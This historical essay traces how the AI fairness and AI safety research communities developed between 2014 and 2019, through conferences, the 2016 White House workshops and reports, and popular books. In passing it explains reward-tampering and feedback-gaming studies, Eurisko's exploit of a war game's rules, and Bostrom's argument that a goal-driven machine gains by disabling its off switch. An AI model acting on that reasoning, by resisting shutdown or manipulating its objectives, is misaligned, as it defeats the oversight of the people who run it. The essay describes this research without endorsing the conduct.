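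OpenAI had also built a detector that identified about 95 per cent of the full model's writing, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. If the model wrote 100 of 10,000 comments, and the detector was wrong about 5 per cent of both machine and human writing, it would correctly flag 95 of the model's comments and wrongly flag 495 written by people.

OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean either that the model was never very dangerous or that the delay helped. Other developers had released larger models since August, and OpenAI finished its programme partly to give the field a complete example. Staged release can give researchers time to study a model, as it did here, but only if the model stays private and competitors wait. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes a later leak of the image generator Stable Diffusion, 12 days after its makers had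 put it online for limited use.

OpenAI had become known for withholding GPT-2 on safety grounds, but when it released the model it also adopted a disclosure method from fairness research. It published a model card based on the format that Mitchell and colleagues had presented at FAT* in January of the same year. For the card, OpenAI staff tested GPT-2 for some gender, racial and religious biases. They called the tests incomplete and asked for common standards.

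### What each side could find and trust

Researchers searching the ACM's library for earlier work would find the FAT* papers from 2019 onward but none of the posts on LessWrong. Someone who followed safety research through the forums could easily miss an article in a law review. Scholars who try to study both fields still face this problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, took their ethics papers from the proceedings of two conferences, FAccT and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. For safety, they had to extend an existing collection with papers from 35 organisations and various individuals. They knew that safety researchers often discuss new work in blog posts, but left these out because they usually lack the standard records that such a study needs.

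They explained that no peer-reviewed conference was exclusively about AI safety. Their papers go up to July 2025, and the claim still appears to hold if "exclusively" is read strictly. The IEEE, an engineering society, has held a reviewed conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning since 2023, but it also covers privacy and fairness. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention as an attempt to connect the fields, deliberately covers both.

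The difference in venues also affected which work researchers had reason to read and answer. A doctoral student in fairness needed peer-reviewed papers to get a job and would have gained little professionally from a careful reply to a LessWrong post. MIRI's staff, who had stopped trying to persuade the wider field, also had little reason to rewrite their ideas for FAT* reviewers.

The two communities' views on secrecy were harder to reconcile. Fairness researchers studied systems that made decisions about people who could not inspect them, so they regarded disclosure as part of the remedy. Bostrom and Soares saw disclosure as a possible cause of harm because they were thinking about knowledge that anyone could copy and that could not be withdrawn once released. Both positions are reasonable for the cases their holders had in mind. Both also applied to GPT-2, because outsiders needed access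 to the model to study its biases, but the same access would let others misuse it.

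## Fairness and safety at machine learning conferences

The two communities read different publications, but many of their members went to the same two conferences, NIPS every December and ICML every summer. Most people there worked on neither subject. NIPS had almost 4,000 attendees in 2015 and 8,000 registrations two years later, so a workshop there gave its organisers an audience well beyond their own circle. Apart from individual papers, these were the main events on fairness and safety at machine learning and general AI conferences:

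| Year | Event | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | FAT/ML workshop, NIPS | Fairness |
| 2015 | FAT/ML workshop, ICML | Fairness |
| 2015 | Algorithms Among Us, NIPS | Both |
| 2016 | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, ICML and NIPS | Safety |
| 2016 | Machine Learning and the Law, NIPS | Law, including fairness |
| 2017 | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, ICML | Safety |
| 2017 | "The Trouble with Bias", keynote at NIPS | Fairness |
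| 2017 | Aligned Artificial Intelligence, NIPS | Safety |
| 2018 | FAT/ML workshop, ICML | Fairness |
| 2018 | Ethical, Social and Governance Issues in AI, NeurIPS | Mainly fairness and regulation |
| 2019 | Workshops at the general AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI | Safety |
| 2019 | Safe Machine Learning, ICLR (workshop) and ICML (tutorial) | Both |
| 2019 | Workshop on gaps between fairness, ethics and safety, NeurIPS | Both |

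### Algorithms Among Us

Osborne, Weller and Shanahan held *Algorithms Among Us*, a six-hour symposium on the social effects of machine learning, on 10 December 2015 during NIPS in Montreal. The Future of Life Institute co-sponsored it. The organisers warned machine learning researchers that if they didn't take part in public debate they would become "the victim of it", as the organisers thought genetic engineers had.

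According to CSER's *NIPS 2015*, Cynthia Dwork sat on the afternoon panel about near-term issues. She returned in the evening to discuss research priorities with Nick Bostrom, Shane Legg of DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Andrew Ng of Baidu, Percy Liang and others. Dwork, a founder of fairness research, was therefore on the same panel as Bostrom, the best-known writer on superintelligence. But the organisers had named privacy, military robotics, employment and liability as their particular concerns and did not mention discrimination, although FAT/ML had met at NIPS a year earlier. The Puerto Rico programme, which Murray Shanahan had also helped to organise, left out discrimination too.

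*Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (Krakovna, 2015) describes an exchange between Ng and Shanahan about general AI. Ng, who had once compared worrying about general AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, now compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Alpha Centauri. He said nobody could predict anything more than five years ahead. Shanahan replied that in that case nobody could rule out general AI in 20 years either. Ng did agree that somebody other than himself should work on long-term safety.

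Participants from both sides talked with one another more about interpretability, which means making a system's decisions understandable to people. LeCun thought its main benefit was robustness, which engineers could get in other ways. Liang wanted it because researchers had to explain to the rest of the world what their systems were doing. Dwork said they needed a clearer definition before they could conclude anything.

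### From reliability to alignment

Safety researchers gave their first regular workshop a name that any engineer could accept, "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild." Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford doctoral student who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, ran it at ICML in June 2016 with five colleagues, including Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor of MIRI. In the call for papers, Steinhardt (2016) asked how anyone could be confident that a system that had performed well would keep doing so when its surroundings changed, and gave self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants as examples.

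The workshop met again at NIPS that December with 29 papers. CSER, a co-sponsor, wrote that such workshops "embed safety in the wider field, and provide a publication venue". The organisers asked what would make autonomous systems safe once there were too many for people to monitor, though they did not mention superintelligence. Several papers were clearly about controlling advanced AI. Stuart Armstrong and Jan Leike, for example, studied a program that learns what its reward is while trying to maximise it, which gives it an incentive to influence what it learns.

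Lawyers and machine learning researchers held their own symposium at NIPS 2016. Krakovna (2016), in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, counted this symposium and a workshop on interpretability as "near-term AI safety", although the papers she went on to describe all came from the long-term side. An attendee, gcr (2017), recorded a warning in *NIPS ML in the Law symposium 2016 notes* about technical people who "fly in and fix everything". Lawyers had studied discrimination for decades, and the attendee thought engineers should build on that work even if it slowed them down.

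By December 2017 the organisers were confident enough to call a workshop *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*. Ian Goodfellow of Google Brain spoke there about adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a program give a wrong answer. A criminal might use one to fool a driverless car. Goodfellow's long-term worry was that an advanced machine might find such inputs for its own reward function, and so calculate with high confidence that it was doing well when it was not. Gillian Hadfield, an economist and law professor, compared the goals that designers give machines to contracts, which never cover every eventuality. In *Deep Safety* (Future of Life Institute, 2017), Krakovna thought it was harder to specify goals for machines, because people who sign a contract share some common sense.

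### "The Trouble with Bias"

Fairness research was much more prominent at that conference. Hanna Wallach, who had spoken at the first FAT/ML workshop, was now a programme chair of NIPS. Microsoft's *Debugging data* reports that she and the other chairs added fairness, accountability and transparency to the list of subjects for submitted papers. Kate Crawford gave a keynote, "The Trouble with Bias".

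Crawford began with the word "bias". To a statistician, it means a systematic error in an estimate, so a system can be unbiased in that sense and still treat people unfairly. She then distinguished harms of allocation from harms of representation, as Reisman and colleagues later did in their plan for impact assessments. She had also set out the distinction in a 2017 paper with Solon Barocas, Aaron Shapiro and Wallach. Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias* quoted her as saying that harms of representation occur "when systems reinforce the subordination of some groups along the lines of identity". One of her examples was Google Translate, which turned two Turkish sentences into "She is a nurse" and "He is a doctor", although Turkish uses the same pronoun for men and women.

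One harm can lead to the other, since an employer who sees one of the arrest ads Latanya Sweeney studied may reject the applicant. But Crawford argued that the stereotype of black people as criminals was harmful even if nobody lost a job.

According to *NIPS 2017 Notes* (Abel, 2017), Kate Crawford explained that researchers had concentrated on allocation because it is immediate and easy to measure. Banks record loan refusals, for example, but nobody has a simple count of damaged reputations. She also criticised deleting offensive associations from data until it is neutral, since somebody has to decide what neutral means. She closed by raising the Trump administration's request for software to screen people at the border, and asked whether there were things machine learning researchers should not build.

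Krakovna enjoyed the keynote and again counted it as near-term safety. In her report on the conference, she concluded that near-term safety was now mainstream and that long-term safety was slowly becoming so.

### Interpretability

Finale Doshi-Velez had been on the near-term panel at Algorithms Among Us. In 2017 Been Kim organised an interpretability workshop at ICML with Adrian Weller, who also helped organise the reliability workshop there. That year Doshi-Velez and Kim published *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, which gave both safety and discrimination as reasons for wanting explanations.

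"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) argued that people need an explanation when they cannot fully state what they want from a system. Nobody can list every situation in which a complicated machine might fail, so testing alone will not show that it is safe. A lender may want fair decisions without being able to turn "fair" into a formula, and the data may contain a prejudice nobody thought to look for. In both cases, someone who can follow the system's reasoning may notice a problem that no test covered.

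They also proposed three ways to test the quality of an explanation. The most convincing and most expensive is to give it to its intended users, such as doctors, and see whether they do their real work better. A cheaper test asks ordinary people to do a simplified task, such as predicting the system's answer from its explanation. The cheapest involves no people and uses a substitute measure, such as the number of rules in the model, which is reliable only if earlier experiments have linked it to human understanding.

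Krakovna wanted to use interpretability methods on a machine that people might need to switch off. Researchers would look for a part of the network that represents the off switch and check whether it affects the machine's decisions. Such a search could also serve fairness researchers, as could TCAV, the method from Google's PAIR group, but the results would go to different people. A safety engineer may need only a measurement of activity inside the network, which would be useless to a rejected applicant who wants to appeal.

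### Data that changes

Distributional shift, which Amodei and colleagues illustrated with a cleaning robot, also affects programs that only sort pictures. The Future of Life Institute's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* gave the example of a program trained on house cats and dogs, which may have no way to tell that people count wild cats as cats.

In fairness research, a version of this problem could arise even in familiar situations, because a minority can be present in the data and still have little effect on the average. Suppose a speech recogniser misunderstands 5 per cent of what native speakers say and 25 per cent of what others say, and nine users in ten are native speakers. Its average error rate is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 25 = 7 per cent. A second version with error rates of 7 per cent for native speakers and 12 per cent for others averages 7.5 per cent, so a company that looks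 only at the average will keep the first.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), by Hashimoto and three colleagues at Stanford, including Liang, examined what happens when badly served users stop using a system. The next version learns from even fewer of them and serves them worse. As a remedy, the researchers borrowed a method for making systems robust to changed data. It minimises the error under the worst plausible change in the mix of users, rather than the average error. This protects any group above a certain size without recording who belongs to it. The researchers proved that the method limits the minority's error in each round of training, and in a test with text-completion software it made minority users more satisfied.

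Liang had organised reliability workshops and held an FLI grant, so this is one of the clearest cases of a method reaching fairness research through someone who also worked on safety. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019) took the subject to FAT* itself with a tutorial titled "Safe and Reliable Machine Learning". But another standard safety remedy, having a system hold off when it is unsure, transfers badly to fairness problems. An unsure robot can stop and ask, usually with little disruption. A lender's program that declines to decide whenever it is unsure will turn away the people with the thinnest records, the same people fairness researchers are trying to protect.

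### Systems that change the people they measure

Hashimoto and colleagues' paper was a runner-up for an award at ICML in Stockholm in July 2018. The judges honoured five of the 2,473 submissions, including two on fairness. The other fairness paper, *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, won one of the two main prizes for Lydia Liu, Sarah Dean and three colleagues at Berkeley, including Moritz Hardt, the co-founder of FAT/ML. Both papers were about feedback loops, in which a system's decisions alter the people or data it deals with later.

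Liu and colleagues asked whether a fairness rule helps the group it is meant to protect. Suppose that repaying a loan raises someone's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. For a borrower who repays with probability *p*, the expected change is

75*p* − 150(1 − *p*) = 225*p* − 150,

which is positive only if *p* is above two-thirds. Suppose also that the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it makes money only if *p* is above 0.8. A disadvantaged group has 400 applicants, and the outcome depends on how many of them get loans:

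| Who gets a loan | Loans | Total expected change in scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people with *p* = 0.9 | 100 | +5,250 |
| The same people and 100 with *p* = 0.7 | 200 | +6,000 |
| All of these and 200 with *p* = 0.5 | 400 | −1,500 |

A mild fairness rule could help a group by leading a profit-seeking bank to lend to more of its members, while a stronger rule could lead to so many defaults that the group ends up worse off than with no rule. Liu and colleagues proved that two common rules, statistical parity and equal approval rates among people who would repay, can have either effect. Their model covers only one round of lending and uses credit scores to measure borrowers' welfare, so it leaves out what else a refused applicant might have done with the money.

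Safety researchers also studied a feedback problem. David Krueger and his co-authors described a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee. The robot can make the prediction easier by waking her very early, when she will almost certainly want some. They showed in experiments that some training methods reward a program for changing its task like this, and they found a way to avoid it.

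The bank and the robot both affect the data they are judged on. Liu and colleagues wanted the bank to predict its influence on borrowers and take it into account, whereas Krueger wanted the robot not to use its influence over its owner at all. A designer who gave the robot the bank's objective of improving people's later scores would have to make sure that the robot improved them honestly.

### One programme for both

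Krueger presented this work in May 2019 at the Safe Machine Learning workshop at ICLR in New Orleans. Its organisers included Krakovna, Weller and Silvia Chiappa, a DeepMind researcher who worked on fairness. Their call, ICLR's *SafeML2019*, put fairness, along with side effects and reward hacking, under "specification", one of the three categories that DeepMind's safety team used. They reasoned that a program that learns historical prejudice from its data is pursuing something other than what its designer wanted, much like a robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing any mess. This reasoning applies to an employer who discriminates by accident, but not to one whose unfair software does exactly what he wants.

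About 100 people attended the Safe ML workshop at ICLR. Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, wrote that a main goal was to bring near-term and long-term safety researchers together, but of the 35 accepted papers, 14 were about adversarial examples, five about long-term safety and only two about fairness. The panellists agreed that progress in interpretability would help with every safety problem, and they recommended asking social scientists for more advice on how to define fairness. They also warned that near-term and long-term problems can look alike but need different solutions.

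The following month, Chiappa and Leike gave an ICML tutorial, also called *Safe Machine Learning*, to encourage discussion between researchers in different areas of safety. The outline on Leike's slides lists programs that learn by trial and error before the break and fairness after it.

In December 2019 another group approached the problem from the social sciences, with a one-day workshop at NeurIPS. Its *Workshop Summary* said that researchers in fairness, ethics and safety used the same words differently, which left their conversations "fraught with misunderstandings". The organisers wanted everyone to replace their favourite toy problems (risk scores, runaway trolleys and paperclip maximisers) with real cases. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, opened the day, and Meredith Whittaker gave an interview. Several panellists came from Data and Society, but nobody on the programme was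 then known mainly for research on controlling advanced AI.

### What reviewers accepted

At NIPS in 2017, reviewers accepted 679 of 3,240 papers, or 21 per cent. The safety papers among them contained the kinds of proofs and experiments common in machine learning papers. Kareem Amin and colleagues proved an upper limit on how many mistakes a program makes while learning what people want, provided it can choose its own tasks. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do backflips and also tested their method on Atari games, which other laboratories used to compare programs. Successful fairness papers were similar. Papers that proposed a new definition of fairness in 2017 or 2018 usually also included an algorithm, a theorem, and results on a public dataset.

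Both communities had arguments with no obvious place in conference proceedings. Campolo and colleagues at AI Now argued in 2017 that bias was "long term and structural" and needed research across disciplines. Crawford raised her question about border screening in an invited keynote. No theorem could settle it, and it probably would not have passed review as an eight-page paper.

Superintelligence, too, came up more in talks than in accepted papers. Bostrom spoke at the 2015 symposium, and Pieter Abbeel ended his 2017 keynote by saying that machines "might be smarter than us" at some point. The accepted papers used examples such as lava, coffee and simulated robots. Reviewers kept the language modest, and so did other researchers. When DeepMind researchers presented a program with "imagination" in 2017, Tom Dietterich, who had helped to organise the first reliability workshop, introduced himself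 as the hype police and asked them to withdraw the word.

Safety researchers discussed their larger assumptions outside machine learning conferences. In *Discussion on the machine learning approach to AI safety*, Krakovna described a session she and Leike had run at an effective altruism conference in London. Critch and Krueger, who had each helped organise one of the workshops, later wrote directly about extinction in a long report, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Critch and Krueger 2020). A machine learning researcher who read only conference papers would have seen the most technical part of both fields and might reasonably have thought the fields were closer than they were.

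### The conference's name

In 2018 NIPS attendees argued about the conference's acronym, which is slang for nipples and also an ethnic slur. Women in the field had put up with jokes about it for years. According to the organisers, 90 per cent of the authors who submitted papers in 2017 were men. In December 2017 Kristian Lum, a statistician who taught at the first FAT* conference, had published an account of sexual harassment at statistics and machine learning meetings.

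The conference's board polled past participants, found no consensus, and announced in October 2018 that it would keep the name. Anima Anandkumar led a petition and an online protest, and the board adopted "NeurIPS" in November. A few months later, Anandkumar criticised OpenAI for withholding GPT-2.

Supporters of renaming NIPS came from all over machine learning, and many had never worked on fairness. But fairness researchers had particular reasons to treat the conference as part of their subject. Timnit Gebru and Rediet Abebe had founded Black in AI because so few black researchers attended the conference, and the network held its first workshop there in 2017. They thought that who builds a system affects which people it serves badly. The standard argument about superintelligence does not depend on who goes to conferences. No safety institute is known to have campaigned over the name, though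 individual researchers may have signed the petition. FLI campaigned instead against lethal autonomous weapons, and in July 2018, at IJCAI in Stockholm, it announced a pledge against them that more than 2,000 people had signed.

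## The White House workshops of 2016

On 3 May 2016 Ed Felten, the deputy chief technology officer of the United States, announced that the White House science office would co-host four public workshops on AI and publish a report later that year. Felten had spoken about accountability at the first FAT/ML workshop in 2014. In his announcement, which Robohub reprinted as *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016), he wrote that AI systems could behave in surprising ways and that people increasingly relied on them to inform decisions and operate machinery. He did not mention discrimination or superintelligence by name.

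Both communities could see the process as a response to their own work. The administration had been publishing on big data and discrimination since 2014, and it released another report on civil rights the same month. In the LessWrong thread *White House announces a series of workshops on AI* (2016), one reader asked what had prompted the sudden interest, and another credited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and FLI's open letter.

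A further event at Stanford brought the official total to five:

| Date | Place | Subject | Hosts besides the science office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | Law and governance | University of Washington, National Economic Council |
| 7 June | Washington | AI for social good | Two associations of computer scientists |
| 23 June | Palo Alto | Emerging topics | Stanford University |
| 28 June | Pittsburgh | Safety and control | Carnegie Mellon University |
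| 7 July | New York | Social and economic effects | New York University, National Economic Council |

The Seattle workshop was largely a lawyers' event. Tech Policy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists ten speakers, none of whom worked for a safety institute. They included Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, who published their *Nature* article five months later, and Oren Etzioni, who had accused Stuart Russell's side of a "Frankenstein complex". In Washington, researchers described using AI to track whales and turtles and to plan patrols against poachers. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft gave one of the two keynotes there and also spoke in Pittsburgh three weeks later.

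### Pittsburgh: safety and control

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Upcoming workshops on future of AI* (2016), suggested that the Pittsburgh workshop might be the most relevant to its readers. The workshop's organisers were concerned with a more ordinary problem than superintelligence. They wrote in Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that AI was held back mainly by a lack of confidence that it would behave safely. Their example was a driverless car crossing a highway construction zone on a rainy night. Engineers would find it hard to vouch for such a car because it keeps learning after they have tested it and may meet other systems that are also learning. The organisers wanted AI researchers to work with specialists in assurance, who gather evidence that a system will do what it should before anyone depends on it.

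William Scherlis, who ran the workshop, thought engineers had a chance to make safety part of their normal practice while the field was young. He hoped they could do this without giving up much functionality, and even become more productive (Spice, 2016, *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control*).

Seventeen experts spoke on the public day, 28 June. They came from universities, Google, Microsoft, Uber, a car parts maker and government bodies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. None represented a safety institute, though at least two, Tom Dietterich and Manuela Veloso, had FLI grants.

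The safety community had a larger part in a smaller technical workshop the day before. Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* lists nine speakers, including Horvitz, Richard Mallah of FLI and Dario Amodei, who had just published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Horvitz raised the subject of superintelligence, to some amusement in the audience. Mallah argued that even a slight mismatch between a machine's values and people's could do great harm. Amodei regarded long-term dangers as extreme versions of accidents and thought making current systems safe was the best way to prepare for them. One attendee worried about long-term control was surprised by how few people there took it seriously. "Safety" in Pittsburgh therefore mostly meant engineering assurance, and the speakers who went beyond that did so before the main event.

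Fairness received some attention. Anupam Datta, who had worked on the audit of Google's job ads, spoke on the public day in a session on mathematical models and reasoning. At the technical workshop, somebody raised the problem that mostly white people in America and Britain would be deciding the ethics of AI systems. Andrew Moore, Carnegie Mellon's dean of computer science, replied that society, regulators, manufacturers and human rights organisations would have to work that out together.

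### New York: the next five to ten years

Nine days after the public workshop in Pittsburgh, Crawford and Meredith Whittaker chaired AI Now at New York University. Twelve days before AI Now, Crawford had published her essay calling superintelligence a distraction. Google and Microsoft supported the event, and Microsoft said in its *Recap* (2016) that it was honoured to have Crawford represent it there.

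The AI Now Institute, which grew out of the symposium, records that 100 experts spent the day in a closed workshop and then joined a free public session in the evening. The organisers had sent them primers on inequality, labour, health care and ethics. They had also planned to cover financial markets, but dropped that theme. They limited the discussion to the next five to ten years, which excluded superintelligence without the need for an argument, since hardly anyone expected it so soon.

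Crawford called the four subjects "the structural issues of the present", according to NYU Law's *NYU’s Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium on implications* (2016). She wanted to know who would benefit from AI systems, who would decide how they worked and who would face the risks. Panellists discussed consent to the use of personal data, footage from police body cameras and the effect of AI on incomes. But Jason Furman, Obama's chief economic adviser, told the symposium that productivity was growing too slowly and that his biggest concern about AI was not having enough of it.

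### Who went to both

Boing Boing's *White House contends with AI's big social challenges, July 7/NYC* (2016) advertised Genevieve Bell of Intel, the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal, Yann LeCun of Facebook, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind and Latanya Sweeney. None of them spoke in Pittsburgh, nor did Crawford, Whittaker or Furman. Veloso, who spoke in Pittsburgh, also took part in the New York symposium, as did Peter Asaro, another FLI grant holder. There may have been others among the 100 experts.

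Microsoft and Google sent different people to the two events. Microsoft had Horvitz and Jeannette Wing in Pittsburgh and Crawford in New York. Google had Amodei and Sarah Loos in Pittsburgh and Whittaker in New York. Nobody on the advertised New York list was a researcher known mainly for work on controlling advanced AI. The person on it closest to the safety community was Suleyman, who ran a company but had helped organise FLI's Puerto Rico conference.

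Both groups knew about the other's event. TagTeam's *SafArtInt 2016* (2016) preserves a notice of the Pittsburgh workshop in a collection of links for Data and Society. The workshops probably drew different guests more because of their hosts than because of the White House. An institute for software research and an institute for information law naturally invited the experts they knew, though the science office had also given them different subjects.

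### What the public told the government

The science office also asked for written comments and received 161. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces extracts that MIRI chose because they dealt with safety or the long term, so they don't show what most commenters wrote about. Bostrom proposed four research topics that he thought researchers could already start on, including how to keep an algorithm from resisting interruption. Andrew Critch of MIRI wanted machine learning researchers to adopt the habits of computer security specialists, who try to break into their own systems. He thought the usual practice of building something to see what happens would be a poor way to approach a superintelligent machine.

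AAAI, the main association of AI researchers, agreed that safety needed urgent work but did not accept superintelligence as the reason. It proposed a discipline of "AI Safety Engineering" and suggested that government consider limiting the speed of automated decisions in some settings, because systems such as stock-trading programs act faster than people can check them. It also reported that most AI researchers were sceptical of the prospects Bostrom had described.

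### The October reports

The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates federal science policy, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* on 12 October 2016. Felten co-chaired the subcommittee that drafted the report. One chapter covers both fairness and safety, with roughly two pages on each. The council connected fairness with decisions about people and safety with the control of physical equipment, the same two uses of AI that Felten had mentioned in May. It then wrote that "at a technical level, the challenges of fairness and safety are related." In both, engineers try to prevent unintended results and to gather evidence that gives others good reason to trust a system.

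The fairness pages draw heavily on the fairness community. They discuss ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS and a report on predictive policing co-written by David Robinson, another speaker at the first FAT/ML workshop. They also use an example from Moritz Hardt, who co-founded the workshops, to show how unfairness can arise without prejudice in the data. A website tries to detect false names, and its software learns that a first name nobody else has is often invented. Suppose 9,950 users share 500 first names and 50 minority users share 200 different ones, with every name in each set equally common. Almost nobody in the majority will have a unique name, but about 39 of the 50 minority users will. The software will therefore wrongly flag most of the minority because the group is small.

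The council took one remedy from the Pittsburgh workshop, where Moore had argued that because nobody could fully understand these systems, engineers should list the bad outcomes they could imagine and test for each. The council put his advice in the fairness section and applied it to the photo software that had labelled black people "gorillas". The software was accurate on most photographs, so its makers would have needed to test specifically how it labelled faces. Officials had heard from both groups, so they could use one group's idea to address the other's concern.

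The safety pages quote the five problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* at length. They also urge AI researchers to learn from people who build aircraft, bridges and power plants, because these older engineering fields have moved from intuition to established theory and are better at making predictable systems.

The council gave superintelligence less than a page, in an introductory section on the current state of AI. It thought human-level AI was at least decades away and concluded that fears about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It reasoned that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified: deal with present risks to security, privacy and safety, and pay for some research on longer-term ones.

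This is a good argument for work that helps in both cases, such as making systems testable. It is weaker for research that would be useful only if superintelligence were possible, like most of MIRI's. A government that believed Bostrom would presumably have spent much more on such research. The council's confidence about timing was also hard to reconcile with a survey it cited, co-written by Bostrom, in which half the AI researchers surveyed gave human-level AI at least a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2040. The council treated such forecasts as highly uncertain, partly because a review of 95 predictions, led by Stuart Armstrong of FHI, had found that forecasters since 1950 mostly expected human-level AI "in the next 20 years".

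The council made 23 recommendations, and those on fairness relied most directly on powers the government already had. It told federal agencies to make sure, with evidence, that any AI they used for important decisions about individuals was effective and fair. It also told them to review the terms of their grants to states and cities. If a federal grant paid for a county's bail score, the agency could require the county to show that the score was transparent and fair. On safety, the council asked AI researchers and safety engineers to work together towards a mature safety profession, but nobody could enforce this request. For the long term, it told its own subcommittee to watch for milestones on the way to general AI and asked companies to warn the government when one was near. Researchers at the workshops had suggested several milestones, such as a robot that could do all routine housework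 as well as a person. Another recommendation asked universities to teach ethics, security, privacy and safety in AI courses.

The companion document, the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), set out what federal agencies should study. Of its seven strategies, the third covers ethical, legal and social questions, including fairness, and the fourth covers safety and security. Under the fourth, the council came closer to the safety institutes' concerns than it had in the main report, asking for research on systems that rewrite their own software and on how machines could learn people's values. The government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, more than 100 times FLI's first round of grants.

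The workshops had separated the researchers by subject, and the officials then combined what they had heard. The council could do this without asking Crawford to respond to Amodei, or asking the two to agree on which risks deserved more money. MIRI nevertheless called the result "very promising", pointing to the recommendation to invest in longer-term research. Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016) was less favorable, noting that the administration had left most of the bigger questions to future legislators.

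### Obama's interview

Wired published an interview with President Obama the day the main report came out. He had spoken in August with Joi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab, and Scott Dadich, the magazine's editor, according to Slice of MIT's *Media Lab Director Joi Ito on Obama and AI*. Dadich asked about Musk's and Bostrom's fears, and the Future of Humanity Institute later posted the exchange on its website.

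Obama thought general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. But he saw some prudence in looking for benchmarks that would show it approaching, so that a later generation could "see it coming and figure it out". If solving the control problem took as long as Bostrom thought it might, such a warning could come too late.

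On present harms, Obama talked about work and wages. He said AI could create enormous prosperity, but he also warned, "It could increase inequality. It could suppress wages" (ETCentric, *President Obama and MIT Media Lab Director Talk Future of AI*, 2016). The conversation also covered the lack of diversity in technology, which the council had documented. Only 13.7 per cent of participants at NIPS in 2015 were women.

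### January 2017

The administration published one more report, on automation and jobs, before Obama left office. The October recommendations were only advice, so President Trump's officials did not have to review grants or watch for milestones. By July 2017, according to Crawford and Whittaker, the science office was no longer working actively on AI policy. The fairness and safety communities had both lost a host that was willing to listen to them.

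The research plan lasted longer. In June 2019 President Trump's science office issued an update, the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan* (2019), which added an eighth strategy on partnerships with universities, companies and allies. In the Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), President Biden's officials judged the 2019 strategies still broadly valid. Ethics and safety therefore remained separate federal research priorities under three presidents.

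## The popular books of 2014–2019

The White House's main AI report covered fairness and safety in the same chapter, but popular books on the two subjects mostly had different authors. Between 2014 and 2019, eight books brought one concern or the other to general readers, although several came from academic presses. Nick Bostrom, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell wrote about machines more capable than people. Frank Pasquale, Cathy O'Neil, Virginia Eubanks, Safiya Noble and Ruha Benjamin wrote about software that was already scoring, sorting or depicting people.

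### Machines more capable than people

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that an intelligence explosion might come with little warning once a machine could improve its own design. He told Khatchadourian that the brains of a village idiot and a scientific genius are almost identical, so researchers who had taken decades to build a machine as clever as the idiot might need only one more small step to build one as clever as the genius. Bostrom combined this argument with instrumental convergence, the thesis that nearly any final goal gives a machine reason to stay switched on and gather resources.

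The argument for that last claim uses only simple arithmetic. Suppose a machine would achieve its goal with probability *p* if nobody interfered, and its operators have a one in ten chance of switching it off before it finishes. Its chance of success is then 0.9*p*. Disabling the switch raises this to *p*, whether the goal is curing a disease or winning a board game. Extra money or computers would usually raise *p* too. The argument fails for goals that a shutdown would serve. It also assumes a machine that plans ahead and acts only to achieve its goal, which Bostrom thought likely. He considered a machine that only answered yes or no, but wasn't sure it would be safer, because something that pursued goals might develop inside it.

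Existing machines offered only distant analogies to superintelligence. Khatchadourian describes Eurisko, a program from 1981 that taught itself a naval war game. After ten thousand practice matches, it settled on a fleet of thousands of small ships that could not move, most of them expendable, and easily beat its human opponents in a national tournament. They insisted on new rules, but Eurisko won again the next year by sinking its own damaged ships. It was nowhere near superintelligent, but it had followed a stated goal to a result that nobody wanted.

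Tegmark, the physicist who had co-founded FLI, wrote *Life 3.0* (2017) in a lighter style. The title refers to a third stage of life. Bacteria change only by evolving, people can also learn new skills, and the third stage could redesign its body as well as its mind. Tegmark described a dozen possible scenarios, from a benevolent AI dictatorship to human extinction, and asked readers which they would prefer. He accepted the argument about survival and resources, and thought the danger lay in competence rather than malice, comparing it to engineers who flood an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam without hating the ants.

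Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), added a proposed solution, the uncertain machine that he was already studying at Berkeley. He summed it up in three principles, which Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) compared to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics:

1. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. It starts out unsure what those preferences are.
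3. Human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

Russell wrote in a separate essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, that people "cannot necessarily articulate" their values, so he did not simply ask engineers to write those values into the machine.

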